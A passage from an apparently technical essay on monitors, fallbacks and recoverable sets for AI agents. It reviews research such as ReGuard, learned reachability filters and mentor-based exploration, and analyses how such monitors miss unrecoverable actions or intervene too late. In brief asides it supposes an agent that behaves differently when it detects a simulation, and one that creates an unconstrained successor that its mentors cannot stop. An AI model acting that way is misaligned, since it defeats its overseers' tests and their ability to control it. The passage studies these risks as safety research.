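Suppose the company trains such a network on a simulated copy of its account, with g(x) as the money left under the monthly limit. The agent proposes a large computing job that the provider bills in instalments and won't cancel. Just after the job starts, the account has $40 left, so g(x′) = 40. But the remaining instalments will take it at least $20 over the limit whatever the agent does, so the best next value is −20. With γ = 0.99, the target for the update is

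0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × min(40, −20) = 0.4 − 19.8 = −19.4.

If the network's current estimate for the job is +25, the update moves it down towards −19.4. A smaller job that leaves $70 now and at least $30 later has a target of 0.7 + 29.7 = 30.4. After enough updates, the monitor blocks the large job and allows the small one. When the monitor intervenes, the fallback takes the action with the highest value. The network also has to learn the −20 from runs that exceeded the limit, and repeated updates carry that result backwards one step at a time.

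Without the discount, the equation has more than one solution. Q = −1,000 everywhere satisfies it as long as no margin is lower than that, so training could produce a network that blocks everything. With γ below 1 there is only one solution, but it is slightly too optimistic. Suppose the account shows $40 for n steps before an unavoidable overspend of $20. The exact solution is then 40 − 60 × 0.99ⁿ, which becomes positive at n = 41. A state 41 steps from certain failure therefore counts as safe, even if the network solves the equation exactly. Raising γ to 0.999 postpones the problem to about 400 steps.

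For driving, Pandya and colleagues add a target set, as the definition of the recoverable set does. Let h(x) be positive inside the target and negative outside it. The equation becomes

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) min{ h(x′), g(x′) } + γ min{ g(x′), max{ h(x′), max_a′ Q(z′, a′) } }.

Any error from discounting is now on the cautious side. Because h is negative until the car arrives, a safe but very slow recovery can count as a failure, and a car that can never arrive always has a negative value. This version suits the company better because the company also defines recovery with a target and a deadline.

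### Steering, shopping and giving advice

Pandya and colleagues trained a guardrail called ReGuard, a language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the driving task, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two fixed obstacles. Every half-second, ReGuard receives a text description of the distances and angles and steers left, right or straight on. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that received the car's exact position and heading succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. GPT-5 with minimal thinking, the best of the language models without this training, succeeded in 39.5%. Newer models would probably do better.

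Pandya and colleagues also trained fallbacks on labels for single actions instead of on the outcomes of whole runs, and the quality of the labels mattered a great deal. The fallback succeeded in 44.4% of runs when a language model supplied the labels, compared with 81.9% when they came from the policy with full access to the state. A company that asks a language model to judge its agent's actions in advance may therefore get a much worse fallback than one that can see how the actions turn out.

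Another comparison used a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text and whose only fallback is to stop. Pandya and colleagues trained this monitor to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it switched the simulation off just before each crash. The simulated car can't brake, so on a road it would have hit the obstacle. The monitor got no more cars to the goal than the unprotected agents did.

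Giving this monitor a steering fallback barely helped, even one that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole time. The monitor detected danger only one step ahead, when steering could no longer prevent the crash. Engineers can't choose the monitor and the fallback separately, because a good fallback is of little use if the monitor activates it too late.

ReGuard's own monitor had the less obvious fault of passing many actions that its fallback could not recover from. Pandya and colleagues checked whether the fallback could still have kept the car safe after each action that agents proposed. The monitor correctly passed 99% of the recoverable actions but caught only 56% of the unrecoverable ones (a reported true-negative rate of 0.56). Pandya and colleagues conclude that the value function overestimates the fallback's ability to recover.

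That value function agreed closely with the one computed from the full state, with an F1 score of 0.99 (a measure of classification accuracy whose maximum is 1). So ReGuard had learned quite well where a very good driver could still recover, but its own fallback could not drive that well. The alert driver and the delayed emergency brake differed in the same way in the example of the car and the wall. A natural remedy is to freeze the fallback after training and learn a second value function for what it does, replacing the maximum over actions in the equation with the fallback's own action.

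The shopping task is much closer to the company's problem, but it provides little evidence. A simulated online shop presents a cart with up to ten items, and the agent may remove five before checkout. The total must be under $50, and the margin is the budget minus the total. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did too, without any training for the task, while three smaller models, also without training for it, succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, the difference between five and seven could easily be luck. The task is also simple, since removing the five most expensive items is always the best plan.

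In the last task, ReGuard advises a driver, played by another language model, instead of steering. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so the task tested only whether it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard gave advice only when its monitor flagged danger, an ordinary simulated driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. A second simulated driver did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent. ReGuard adapted by stressing the danger and using capital letters, which raised the success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%, but this driver still failed in 57.1% of runs. The company's fallback has the same weakness if it relies on alerting an engineer who has learned to ignore alerts.

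### When nobody can write the simulator

The driving simulator had exact equations of motion and a formula for the distance to the nearest obstacle. Nobody has equations for how an open bag of sweets moves when a robot picks it up, or a formula for how close it is to spilling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned substitutes for both in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They represent the state as an encoding of camera images. A world model, here a neural network, predicts the next encoding from the current one and the robot's action. The failure label comes from a classifier trained on images that people marked as showing a spill or not.

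The researchers then trained the value function entirely on the world model's predictions, so this stage caused no real spills. The world model did have to learn from real spills, and 150 of the 1,300 recorded runs used to train it were demonstrations in which sweets fell out of the bag.

In a simulated car problem with a known correct answer, the learned fallback avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 states where this was possible, compared with 246 for a fallback given the car's exact position. In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, the share of runs in which a block was knocked over fell from 36% to 20%. In one of these runs, the value function indicated unavoidable failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected fallen blocks only at step 28. On a real robot arm with a badly trained controller, the filter cut the number of runs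 with spills from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15, and in three of those four only one sweet spilled.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the effect of gaps in the training data. They trained one world model on data from a car that had never turned right. The filter then classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car, so the learned set was too small. On the arm, they trained the filter with red bags of Skittles. It still worked with green and purple Skittles bags, but it failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer and differ in weight, so the set was too large for those bags. A learned set is too small when the data lacks a way to recover and too large when the data lacks a way to fail, as with the half-price offer.

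The learned function also averages over possible outcomes, whereas the recoverable set requires success under every disturbance. Suppose a purchase leaves $40 in 99 cases out of 100 and overspends by $2,000 in the other. The average is about +$20, so the monitor would allow the purchase. Nakamura and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the worst of several sampled predictions. This is more cautious but still covers only events that the world model can generate.

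### An exact simulator with a narrow label

Text generation can be simulated exactly when the language model always picks its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), because it then gives the same continuation every time. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses the model's internal representation of the latest token as the state. A classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, provides the failure label. The value function predicts whether the model will produce something offensive if nobody intervenes.

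For one version of Llama 2, the monitor caught 98% of offensive completions and correctly passed 75% of harmless ones. When the filter predicts an offensive completion, it shifts the model's internal representation slightly toward a higher value. Across five models, this made 54% to 85% of responses inoffensive for prompts that would otherwise have produced offensive ones.

The filter can also succeed by steering a model into nonsense, because the label measures only offensiveness. One steered response includes an invitation to imagine being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". In all five models, the steered responses were less closely related to their prompts than those produced with the two rival methods that Karnik and Bansal tested. As with the company's list of failures, a perfect simulator doesn't help if the label leaves out most of what people want.

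### Returning to where the original driver is safe

In these methods, engineers decide in advance what counts as failure, and the fallback tries to avoid it. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) also gives the fallback a set of states to reach. Guan and Li estimate the states from which an existing neural-network driver would stay safe if left alone, and use these as the target set. A state outside the target set is recoverable if an edited version of the driver can get from there to the target set without a failure on the way. The original driver then takes over again.

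The state is the original driver's own encoding of the traffic scene. The failure label is a collision or a departure from the drivable area in simulated traffic. Guan and Li define

G(x) = βⁿ if the edited driver gets back to the target in n steps without failing, and G(x) = 0 if it doesn't,

where β is slightly below 1, so faster recoveries score higher. Any state with a positive score is recoverable. Because a failure scores zero however far off it is, the discount can't make an unrecoverable state look recoverable, as it could with the $40 account.

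Engineers can't say which states are recoverable until they know how well the edited driver drives, and they can't train that driver efficiently without knowing which states it has a chance of recovering from. Guan and Li therefore estimate G for the current edited driver, change the driver to increase G, and repeat. With exact functions, this provably converges to the largest recoverable set and the fastest way back. In practice, neural networks estimate both, so the system intervenes only when the original driver looks unsafe and G is at least 0.1.

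The test used 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving that researchers can replay in simulation. The original driver failed in 244 of them. The edited driver avoided failure in 117 of these, or 48%, and stayed safe in 1,451 of the 1,464 where the original had been safe. For comparison, Guan and Li retrained the whole network on the same unsafe scenarios. The retrained driver avoided slightly fewer of the failures (45.5%) and stayed safe in only 871 of the 1,464. Restricting changes to the states that need them preserved the driver's existing skill. The remaining 127 failures may have been unrecoverable or just misjudged, and the test doesn't distinguish the two.

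One scenario shows why a fallback needs more than an emergency stop. The car approached a red light while another vehicle pulled in from the side. The original driver braked and hit the other vehicle. The edited driver sped up slightly in three bursts totaling about two seconds and passed safely. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two bursts, the cars collided.

The safety theorem in this work guarantees safety under every "recoverable disturbance", which Guan and Li define as one that leaves the car inside the original driver's safe set or the recoverable set. This makes the theorem weaker than it first appears, because it doesn't limit what other road users might do or establish how often they will push the car outside both sets.

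The choice of target is still interesting for open-ended work, because the company could count its account as recovered once the agent can safely carry on, even if the project is unfinished and last night's files haven't been restored. But the company would need to know from which states the agent stays safe when left alone. Guan and Li can estimate this because they keep the original driver fixed and can watch it in thousands of simulated runs. A company that replaces its agent's language model with a newer one would have to estimate the target again. The estimate would also be wrong if the agent behaved differently when it detected a simulation.

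### How much of an account a company can simulate

The company has one advantage over the robot researchers because it can use a copy of its software as the simulator. The staff can copy the machines, files and databases, let the agent work in the copy, and check whether it overspent or destroyed records. These outcome labels would be quite reliable for failures that happen entirely inside the account.

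They can't copy the customers, suppliers and colleagues. In the copied account, the half-price offer would have no consequences, because no customer would receive it. After thousands of runs, the network would learn that sending such offers is harmless. The company could let a language model play the customer, as Pandya and colleagues did with the driver, but somebody would still have to make the simulated customer hold the company to its offers. If nobody did, the simulator would have the same omission that the list of variables had. Some outcomes are also hard to label because they arrive late. The simulation would have to include a month of purchasing decisions to show whether a subtly wrong forecast did any harm. Pandya and colleagues say that simulators with reliable safety outcomes remain an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

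The definition of failure also has to stay fixed during training. Some changes are easy to accommodate. If the company lowers its spending limit by $200, every margin and every value falls by $200, so the staff can subtract 200 from the network's output. But if they add a new kind of failure, such as making a binding offer without approval, they have to start training again because the old values contain no information about it. ReGuard's training for the shopping task took 150 hours on one graphics processor. That is practical for an occasional change of policy, but not for an agent that meets a new kind of obligation every week.

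Even with a good simulator and a settled definition, the learned boundary is an estimate, not a conservative approximation. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) measured some of the error in such a boundary. They built a digital twin (a simulated copy) of a robot's workspace from 100 photographs and used it to run about 500 disturbed attempts at each of two tasks, picking up a sweet and placing one in a bowl. Their learned value function had a false-safe rate of 0.84% on held-out data from the twin. But the twin had predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures on the real robot. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they count different things, but predicting success for a grasp that fails is the dangerous kind of error. Ahmed and Begum attribute the errors on the real robot to how the twin models physical contact.

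The filter does not guarantee that the next attempt will succeed, but it greatly improved the robot's success rate. The robot completed the tasks in 20% to 25% of real attempts without the filter, and in all 50 attempts at each task with it.

Engineers can add a safety margin. Nakamura and colleagues intervened on the robot arm when the value fell to 0.3 instead of waiting for zero. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) propose training a controller with penalties for failure and a bonus for varying its actions. Few actions are safe near a cliff edge, so the bonus draws the controller towards states with more safe options. A larger bonus keeps it further from the edge, where random errors in its actions are less likely to send it over. In the account, the same training might favour keeping spare budget and several working backups. But a margin protects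 only against errors smaller than itself, so it wouldn't catch an offer to which the simulator assigns no cost.

### Whether broader data would close the gap

The best reply to these objections is that they concern small datasets and narrow simulators. A vast training set of text, video and software logs would include customers who insist on their offers, so a world model trained on it might predict what this one will do. Some evidence supports this. Nakamura and colleagues think their filter worked on new Skittles colours because the image encoder had learned from a large general dataset that the bags were alike. Karnik and Bansal's monitor kept much of its accuracy on two collections of prompts that were not in its training data. GPT-4o matched ReGuard at shopping with no special training, and Pandya and colleagues suggest that this is because web data contains many similar tasks. A model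 trained on text about contracts would very likely recognise the half-price offer as a commitment if somebody asked.

Breadth helps most when an unfamiliar situation works like a familiar one. The M&M's bags looked enough like Skittles bags to be recognisable, but they moved differently, and the filter had no data on how they moved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety. A model can keep everything it needs to predict success at a task while dropping a detail that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. Errors also build up over a long imagined sequence, which is one reason Nakamura and colleagues limited imagined sequences to 25 steps in the car test.

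Another problem, according to the survey, is that an agent searching for the action with the best predicted outcome tends to find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. More data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model badly overestimates the outcomes of a random 1% of actions. If an agent compares 500 actions, the chance that at least one has such an error is over 99%, and the error makes that action look attractive. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the actions an agent will choose.

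A filter could instead detect when it can't judge a situation reliably and hand over to a person. Ahmed and Begum build a simple form of this into their safety score, which falls as the camera's view gets further from the views in the demonstrations. They also tested a common alternative, which trains five copies of a controller and treats disagreement between them as a warning. It barely beat chance at predicting failures (0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), because the copies tended to produce the same wrong action. Their own filter also became unreliable when they moved objects more than five centimetres or turned them more than 30 degrees from their usual positions, which took the objects outside the range it was trained on.

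Detecting unfamiliar inputs works only if the danger looks unfamiliar. A stiff paper bag might well trigger a warning on a robot trained with soft ones. But an email offering a discount looks like millions of other emails, even when the company can't afford to honour the discount. Statistical tests can estimate how often a filter misses such dangers, but only for conditions like those of the test.

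The company can use a learned value function as a monitor inside a set it has already proved recoverable, without relying on the function for a guarantee. The monitor may trigger the proved fallback early, but may never allow an action that leads outside the proved set. In the credits model with the message variable, this could stop the agent from making a change that looks likely to go wrong, even in one of the six states that allow another action. If the monitor is wrong, the company loses some useful work or gets no extra warning, but the proof still holds either way.

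## Extending the set into unfamiliar states

A monitor that never lets the agent leave the proved set keeps the account safe but prevents the company from learning about the states outside it. Open-ended work repeatedly leads to such states, for example when the agent deals with a new supplier, uses an unfamiliar kind of database, or runs a bigger job than anyone has run before. Many of these states are probably recoverable. The company would like to expand the set through experience without the agent causing a disaster in the process.

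### Heaven or Hell

The basic obstacle appears even in a problem with only two actions, neither of which the agent has tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other to a state that gives 0, and the agent can leave neither state. Nothing it can observe beforehand shows which action is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this problem "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, and *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains an early version.

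Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability p. Its expected reward over T steps is pT if the first action leads to Heaven and (1 − p)T if the second one does. At least one of these is no more than T/2, so for any p there is a world in which the agent's expected reward is at most half of what an informed agent would get. Experience can't help, because the agent can only find out which action leads to Heaven by taking an irreversible step.

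Learning theorists call this shortfall **regret**. They usually count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per step shrinks to zero. In Heaven or Hell, regret grows in proportion to T.

Adding a third action that safely does nothing has limited value. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can always abstain and earn 0, or commit and earn at most 1 but possibly lose any amount. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T if every situation is far enough from the familiar ones. Committing might earn 1 every time, in which case an agent that always abstains gives up T in total. Or the reward might fall steadily with distance from familiar situations, in which case a single commitment can lose about as much as a whole run of missed opportunities. For the company, abstaining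 means the agent takes no unfamiliar actions, so it stays in the recoverable set but the set never grows.

### An agent that has to try everything

A natural response is to ask for less, by forgiving past mistakes and requiring only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this is too much. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

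V*(history so far) − V^π(history so far) → 0 with probability 1.

Here V^π is the future reward the agent can expect from its own policy, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to between 0 and 1. V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent stuck in Hell meets this standard because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value never approaches 1, which would mean almost perfect reward from then on. Under this assumption, any event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause E with even a small fixed probability. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or left unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues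 describe the second outcome as incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent tries some plan only nine times in a situation that keeps recurring. Some other computable environment matches the real one exactly through those nine attempts but rewards a tenth with Heaven, where reward is perfect forever. The agent never makes a tenth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. It therefore never reaches Heaven in the second environment and isn't asymptotically optimal there. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often. If one of those plans has a 1% chance of causing E each time, the chance of avoiding E is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004%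 after 1,000.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The event E can be anything, including the loss of the customer records. An agent with this aim will eventually lose them unless it runs out of ways to do so. The company may be glad if it does run out. If the staff take away the agent's permission to delete records and backups, they remove one way of losing them, and hardly anyone would call the agent incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues likewise wouldn't call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

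The theorem does not establish when the disaster happens, and it covers only agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. Requiring only that the average shortfall go to zero leads to nearly the same result. But an agent that maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs can avoid the disaster, because it may decide to stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, one try of the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, any further try is worth at most about 0.455, so it keeps to the safe action for good and may miss a permanent improvement. The theorem does not apply to an agent that accepts this possibility, but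 nothing guarantees that the agent will stop exploring before it does something irreversible.

### Assuming the problem away, or knowing the answer

Most learning theory avoids Heaven or Hell by assuming that every mistake can be repaired, either because somebody resets the agent at regular intervals or because every state can be reached from every other. That assumption is reasonable for a test copy of the account, which the staff can delete and recreate. If it were true of the real account, the company would not need a recoverable set, because every state would belong to it.

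Another approach is to give the agent enough knowledge in advance. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns to act well while respecting a safety limit at every step. The algorithm needs one course of action already known to be safe and a list of every state that each action could lead to, but it doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is.

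Mistakes in the list have the same effects as mistakes in the company's model of its account. As Shi and colleagues explain, listing a danger that doesn't exist keeps the agent from taking a useful action, and omitting a real one, like the half-price offer, can lead it into harm. Their agent also starts over in every episode, whereas the company has only one account.

### Growing outward from safe ground

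An agent can manage with less knowledge if it starts somewhere safe and if nearby states are about equally dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, whose return condition ensures that the agent always has a way back, turns this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP. Each state s has a safety score r(s), which must stay above a threshold. The agent can measure the score only where it is, and the measurements are noisy. The algorithm assumes that the scores of two states differ by at most L times the distance d between them. A statistical model of the measurements gives a lower limit l(s′) for the score at each state s′ already in the safe set. A new state s then passes if, for some such s′,

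l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ threshold.

The agent must also be able to reach the state in one step from the current safe set and return through states that have passed. Among the states in the set that might help expand the set, the agent visits the one it is least certain about, takes a measurement and repeats the process.

Suppose the agent wants to run more forecasting jobs at once, but the shared database fails if its free memory falls below 10%. Each extra job uses at most 4 percentage points, so L is 4. The agent knows that five jobs leave at least 40% free. Twelve jobs would leave at least 40 − 28 = 12%, while thirteen might leave only 8%. The agent increases to twelve jobs and measures 25% free, so it can go to fifteen. At fifteen it measures 14%, which allows one more job, and at sixteen it measures 11% and stops. It has more than tripled the number of jobs without risking the database.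 But if the thirteenth job were a rewrite that nobody could interrupt, the agent would have no way back to twelve, so the algorithm would stop at twelve.

The main theorem guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it could safely reach, up to a small measurement tolerance. It assumes that the number of states is finite and that each move has a known, fixed result. In a test on terrain data from Mars, a simulated rover explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater it could not have left. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. The experiment used less cautious settings than the theorem requires, because a guarantee that holds over many steps at once makes the rover very conservative.

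The memory example works because each job uses a similar amount of memory. If the database also fails with more than thirteen connections, the algorithm would still approve the fourteenth job based on the 25% reading at twelve, and the database would fail with plenty of memory free. An algorithm of this kind can adjust to gradual changes in what it measures, but it can't detect an abrupt limit on a quantity that nobody is measuring.

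Measurements also become less reliable with age in a shared account, because colleagues keep starting jobs. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) adds a second constant, which limits how quickly safety can change over time. If colleagues can use up at most 2 percentage points of memory an hour, a reading of 25% guarantees that the present number of jobs will stay safe for seven and a half hours. By then the agent must have taken a new reading or stopped some jobs. This guarantee requires a known limit on the rate of change, and the company has none for most of what its colleagues, suppliers and customers do.

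### Asking somebody who knows

The remaining option is to let the agent ask a **mentor**, a trusted adviser who can show it what to do in the current state. The agent can then learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to its mentor. It hands over more often when it expects to learn more, and less often over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee outperformed the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed over control in about 7% of steps. Exploring this way is as safe as the mentor is, but Mentee can still walk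 into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

To be safe at those times too, the agent has to know when its experience applies. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first show that an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when its mentor never would and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones.

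The construction places situations on a line divided into sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent predict the right action in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent never gets an answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 steps and is wrong in roughly half of them. If L is 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of completing all million steps safely falls to about 1 in 77,000.

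The agent can avoid catastrophe if its mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. A rule such as "approve purchases below a certain price" has only one unknown number, and a few examples are enough to estimate it closely, provided the prices don't all cluster around the limit. Ten thousand unrelated decisions have no such pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove that in settings where an agent could learn the mentor's rule if mistakes were harmless, it can also learn the rule when mistakes are catastrophic.

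### Infinite states and no resets

The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. There may be infinitely many states, nobody resets the agent, and it has no previous experience of the environment. Regret is the reward the mentor would earn minus the reward the agent earns when both start from the same state and choose their own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

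The main assumption is **local generalization**. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and P(s, a) the probabilities of the next state after action a. Then for any two states,

| P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′)) | ≤ L · distance(s, s′),

where the left side is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome. In other words, if the agent does in s what the mentor would have done in a similar state s′, the results are nearly as they would have been with the mentor's advice for s itself.

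The algorithm runs an ordinary learner that tries to predict the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks back at the unfamiliar states that led it to ask the mentor, and finds the nearest one where the mentor chose the predicted action. If that state is more than a set distance ε away, the agent asks again and does as the mentor says. Otherwise it follows the prediction. It also asks at random from time to time to keep the learner accurate. The states close enough to past advice form a kind of learned safe set, which grows each time an unfamiliar state prompts a question.

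Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time. If the state has n dimensions, meaning that n numbers describe it, both bounds grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, with n = 2 and a million steps, the agent asks about 100,000 random questions, and the learner is still wrong about ten times. The distance ε is 0.01, so each error adds about a 1% chance of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Ten errors add about a 10% chance of losing up to a million steps of reward, so the bound on regret is 100,000.

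| Dimensions | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Steps until the bound is a tenth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | about 934,000 | 10²⁰² |

In ten dimensions, the bound on questions allows the agent to ask for help in more than half of its steps. At one action per second, the bound would take about 300 trillion years to fall to one question every ten steps. Doubling the spread of the states the agent meets also makes one term in the bound 4 times as large in two dimensions, but 1,024 times as large in ten.

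These are worst-case limits, and an agent doing routine work might ask far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues don't regard the algorithm as ready for practical use. They suggest that a collection of past decisions could greatly reduce the questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. The company's records of what its engineers did in earlier incidents might serve as that collection, though they would help least with whatever the company has never done before.

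### What would distance mean here?

Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to put the two far apart. They point out that the agent only needs some way to tell how far the present state is from the nearest relevant one, so nobody has to write the measure down. But their proof requires the agent to judge this distance perfectly, and the filters trained in simulation showed how imperfect real detectors of unfamiliar inputs are.

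For software, it would be better to compare the files that commands change, the permissions they use and the machines they start than to compare their text. Comparing text fails for commands like the mistyped one that deletes shared data. The agent could find out much of what a command does by running it in a test copy. Two programs with quite different code would then count as close if they changed the same table in the same way. Software is the most promising of the three cases, though this method measures only effects that the test copy can show.

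An agent can't try out a contract on a test copy. Two forty-page agreements may differ only in a clause that automatically renews one of them for five years. A useful measure of the distance between contracts would compare obligations, such as the amount, the duration, the notice period and who can cancel. It would also have to reflect the company's own rules. If purchases over $5,000 need a director's approval, the mentor would sign a contract for $4,900 but refer one for $5,100 to a director. The measure must therefore place these two contracts far apart, unless signing the second without approval would do little harm.

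Research is harder still, because a good experiment often differs from everything before it. An agent that asks whenever it reaches something new would ask about most of the experiments worth running. The staff could judge how similar two experiments are by their risks rather than their subjects, comparing the computing cost, the data involved and whether anything leaves the account. An original experiment may then be similar to a routine one. This measure seems right for most forecasting work, but not for research whose results are dangerous.

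All three cases involve the same trade-off. If the description includes only price and duration, two contracts can look identical even though one is ruinous, so local generalization fails. Adding the notice period, the renewal terms and six other features separates them, but with ten dimensions the guarantee is nearly vacuous. To choose a few features that matter, somebody must already know which differences are dangerous.

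### Novelty without distance

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require choosing features. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats rewards as low as −L as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it can gain little from trying anything new but could lose a lot. If it gives probability q to a future in which every reward is −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor takes over whenever this value falls to −1. If L is 999, the mentor takes over by the time q reaches 0.2%.

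The agent gives more weight to such a future when a short computer program could pick out the present moment as the first of its kind. For any event E that a program of K bits can recognise, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so, if L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant. The half-price offer has a fairly short description, "the first email that offers a customer a discount", and the email appears in the agent's own record of actions, so the agent would leave that step to the mentor even if nobody had thought of email as a variable.

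This guarantee weakens quickly as the description gets longer, much as the other weakens as the number of dimensions grows. Every extra bit in the description doubles the L that the agent needs. "A discount the company can't afford" takes many more bits than "the first discount", but the simpler description no longer protects the company once the mentor has sent enough acceptable discounts. The bound on performance also includes a term of 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Even when L is only 999, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has taken about 2 × 10²⁰ steps.

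No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, though Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it. The agent avoids novelties whether they are good or bad, including any simply described achievement beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also create a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

### When the mentor is lost too

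A mentor-based guarantee depends on the quality of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against what the mentor would have earned, so an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret. In their 2024 paper, they suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should attempt it. In the two-dimensional example, the agent asks about 100,000 questions. If the engineer gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000, the company can expect about ten catastrophes from those answers. The questions are also the hard ones, because the agent asks when a state is unlike those it knows.

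Cohen and colleagues observe that people may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they couldn't identify it as dangerous. For example, an engineer acting as mentor would never think of rewriting the company's login system, so they would choose some other action and leave the system intact. But the same engineer might approve the rewrite if the agent proposed it with a plausible explanation. This favours asking the mentor what to do over asking whether a proposed action is safe.

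But the mentor often takes over in a situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee requires that mentors never cause the bad event, even when they inherit the past actions of the agent or other mentors. They leave open how feasible this is. Suppose the agent has replaced half of the company's scheduling programs before it asks for help. The engineer knew the old system well but has never seen this mix of old and new programs, and stopping everything might be as harmful as carrying on.

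The agent therefore needs to ask while the mentor still knows a way back, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer keeps a route to its home state. An engineer who can't judge a new supplier's terms may still know that the company can cancel the order without charge until Friday. That is enough to count the state after the order as recoverable, at least until Friday. If the agent waits until the following Monday to ask, the engineer may have no safe answer to give.

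## Building an environment in which recovery holds

A clause that lets the company cancel an order until Friday makes the order recoverable, even if nobody at the company can predict what the supplier will do. The company can make much more of the agent's work recoverable without such predictions by restricting what the agent can affect and recording the earlier state of whatever it changes. It can then limit its claims of recovery to the work where it has done both.

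A **declared boundary** is the stated list of systems and effects that a recovery claim covers. The state is x = (y, e), where y describes everything inside the boundary and e everything outside. The company claims that the fallback can bring y to an acceptable state by the deadline. Because the claim doesn't cover e, it is worth making only if the agent can change e only through channels the company has listed. Outside events must also be unable to stop the fallback, except those the company has explicitly excluded, such as a day-long outage at the provider.

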